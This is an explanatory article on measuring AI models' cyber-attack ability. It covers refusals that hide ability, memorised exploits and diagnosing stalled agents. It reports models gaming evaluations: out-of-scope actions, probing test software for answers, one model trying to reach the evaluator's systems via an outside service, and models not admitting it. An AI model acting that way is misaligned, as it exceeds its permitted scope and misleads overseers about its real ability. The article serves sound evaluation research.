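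The 32 steps of The Last Ones stay the same from year to year, so they are better than open challenges for measuring change, as long as nobody publishes the solution. But once a model completes all 32 every time, they can't measure its further progress. Open challenges leave more room for improvement, as the two scores of zero on Elite challenges show. A tester who wants both a long-term trend and an idea of what the best models can do needs both kinds of test.

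### Refusals that look like inability

Even a well-designed list of steps can give a misleading score. One reason is that a model may stop because it is unwilling to continue, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did in SecCodePLT. If *r*ₖ is the share of runs reaching stage *k* in which the model refuses, and *a*ₖ is its success rate in the other runs that reach the stage, the measured success rate is

*p*ₖ = (1 − *r*ₖ) × *a*ₖ

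Suppose 100 runs reach a stage. The model refuses in 80 of them and succeeds in 15 of the other 20. Its measured success rate is 15 per cent, but it succeeds in 75 per cent of the runs in which it tries.

Refusals can be common enough to reverse a ranking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied to a range, GPT-6 Astra could succeed on every request it accepted and still score only 8.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 10 per cent if it succeeded on a quarter of those it accepted. The public versions would then rank in the opposite order to the one AISI found on Zero Energy.

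The simplest remedy is to report refusals separately at each stage. This takes little extra work if the harness already records why runs end, but it leaves fewer runs for estimating ability. In the example above, the estimate of 75 per cent is based on 20 runs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 51 to 91 per cent. Those 20 runs may also be unusual, for instance if something in them made the task look more innocent.

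Testing without safeguards gives a more direct answer. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off the developers' filters, which block dangerous requests and replies. Most outside researchers can't, so they can't repeat the test. Even without filters, a model may refuse some requests because its developers trained it to, so refusals are still worth counting.

### Cheating

A model can also get a higher score than it deserves by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The models were supposed to hack, but only within each task's limits. Common violations included looking for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

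All five models for which The Decoder gives figures tried to cheat in some of their runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI used a language model to find these cases, and treats the rates as minimums because the model may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The table counts attempts, so it doesn't mean that 8 to 14 per cent of AISI's published successes are false. AISI says that, as far as it knows, no model cheated successfully in its published results.

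When cheating succeeds, the score depends on how the tester counts it. Suppose an agent completes four of ten runs honestly, completes two by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the tester accepts the cheating, 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, and 50 per cent if the tester discards the two cheating runs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness, and its result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

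If an agent steals a password from the testing software at step 5 and then completes steps 6 to 9 properly, those four steps still show some ability. The tester can treat them like steps from a run that started at step 6, but should not count them as evidence that the agent can get from step 1 to step 9.

Testers can't reliably detect cheating just by asking the model. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases where it did, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

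Reading the transcripts is more reliable but slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that was probably the model rereading earlier text, but a transcript of 15 hours' work is still long. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps testers follow what an agent did and decide which parts to read closely. AISI also warns that checking for cheating delays its results, at a time when evaluators face pressure to work quickly.

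Cheating is harder to define on an open range, because the builders intend no particular route. The models on Zero Energy benefited from an opening that its builders had left by mistake, and AISI reported this as a fault in the range. For a usable definition of cheating, the tester has to specify which systems are off limits, since a list of approved methods would defeat the purpose of leaving the route open.

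An open range may also give agents more reason to cheat. In AISI's July study, a configuration mistake made one task impossible. A model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. When a range has a planned route, a trial run can show in advance that the task is possible. Nobody could confirm this for Zero Energy before a model solved it, so strong isolation is especially important on such a range.

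AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. After the separate incident in which its agents targeted real people and organisations, it had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most evaluation work only around the start of October, so it lost weeks of testing while it built the safeguards.

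### Weaknesses a model may remember

A model can use what it learned in training to exploit a public weakness without breaking any rules, and cutting off internet access does not prevent this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test that uses publicly known weaknesses. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months.

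Memory could explain some of this gap, but the newer weaknesses may also be harder to exploit. A better comparison would use old and new weaknesses of similar difficulty, or two copies of the same network, one with a public weakness and the other with a version of it that the tester had altered. If the model did much worse on the altered version, memory would be a more likely explanation.

On a range, one remembered weakness can raise a model's score for the whole attack. Suppose a three-stage attack begins with a well-known weakness, which a model exploits in 90 per cent of runs. It succeeds at each later stage in 80 per cent of the runs that reach it, so it completes 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.576 ≈ 2.2 stages on average. If an unfamiliar weakness cut the first rate to 40 per cent, the average would fall to about 1.0, even though the model's ability inside the network would be unchanged. A tester can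 see this from the success rate among runs that reach each stage, but not from the average.

Memory probably helps less when the agent has to find a password in documents that the tester invented for the range. A model might therefore look better at breaking in than at exploring the network only because the entry point was well known.

Models tend to memorise solutions to public challenges, and the obvious remedy is to test them on new weaknesses. Irregular develops most of its challenges in-house for this reason. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software, and Irregular separately labels challenges that use older versions with known weaknesses. When a model finds an unknown weakness, Irregular reports it to the company responsible. Once the weakness is public, finding it again can't serve as a fresh test, so Irregular has to keep replacing challenges.

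### Why an agent stops

AISI has warned that an agent may stall on a range because it lacks a particular skill or because it can't keep a long attack organised. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that organisation is a problem. The model solved 20 of 22 short, separate challenges at least once, but its average success rate was only 59 per cent on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, branching scenarios.

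However, the two figures measure different things. A model that succeeds half the time at a task has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. So the model may also have been unreliable at the short challenges, and if it was, the longer ones would be difficult even for a perfectly organised attacker. It would be fairer to compare average success rates on both sets, preferably with the short challenges taken from the longer scenarios.

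On a range, the tester can save the state of every machine when an agent stalls and restart from there. Changing one condition at a time helps narrow down the cause of the stall.

| What the tester changes | Likely cause if the agent now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Adds more tokens | The agent had run out of budget |
| Replaces the agent's long record with a neutral summary of what it found | It had lost track of its own findings |
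| Points out which finding matters | It could not choose the right lead |
| Nothing, but repeats the run several times | It fails often at this point, but not always |

If the agent fails in every case, it probably lacks the skill, or the step itself is broken. If a person can complete the step from the same saved state, the step is not broken. A summary that leaves out the false leads would also point the agent towards the right one.

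Repeating runs gets expensive. Ten runs under each of the four conditions would make 40 runs for one stage and one model, which could cost up to $3,400 at the $85 AISI paid for a full run with Opus 4.6. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends testing once an estimate is precise enough, which could reduce the number of runs. A tester could also restart only at the stages where most runs end.

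Restarts are possible on an open range too, but it is harder to choose where to restart. An agent that has made no visible progress for five hours may be stuck, or it may be halfway through building a tool that will work. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, so a tester who restarted every run after five hours without visible progress might have interrupted some of the successful ones.
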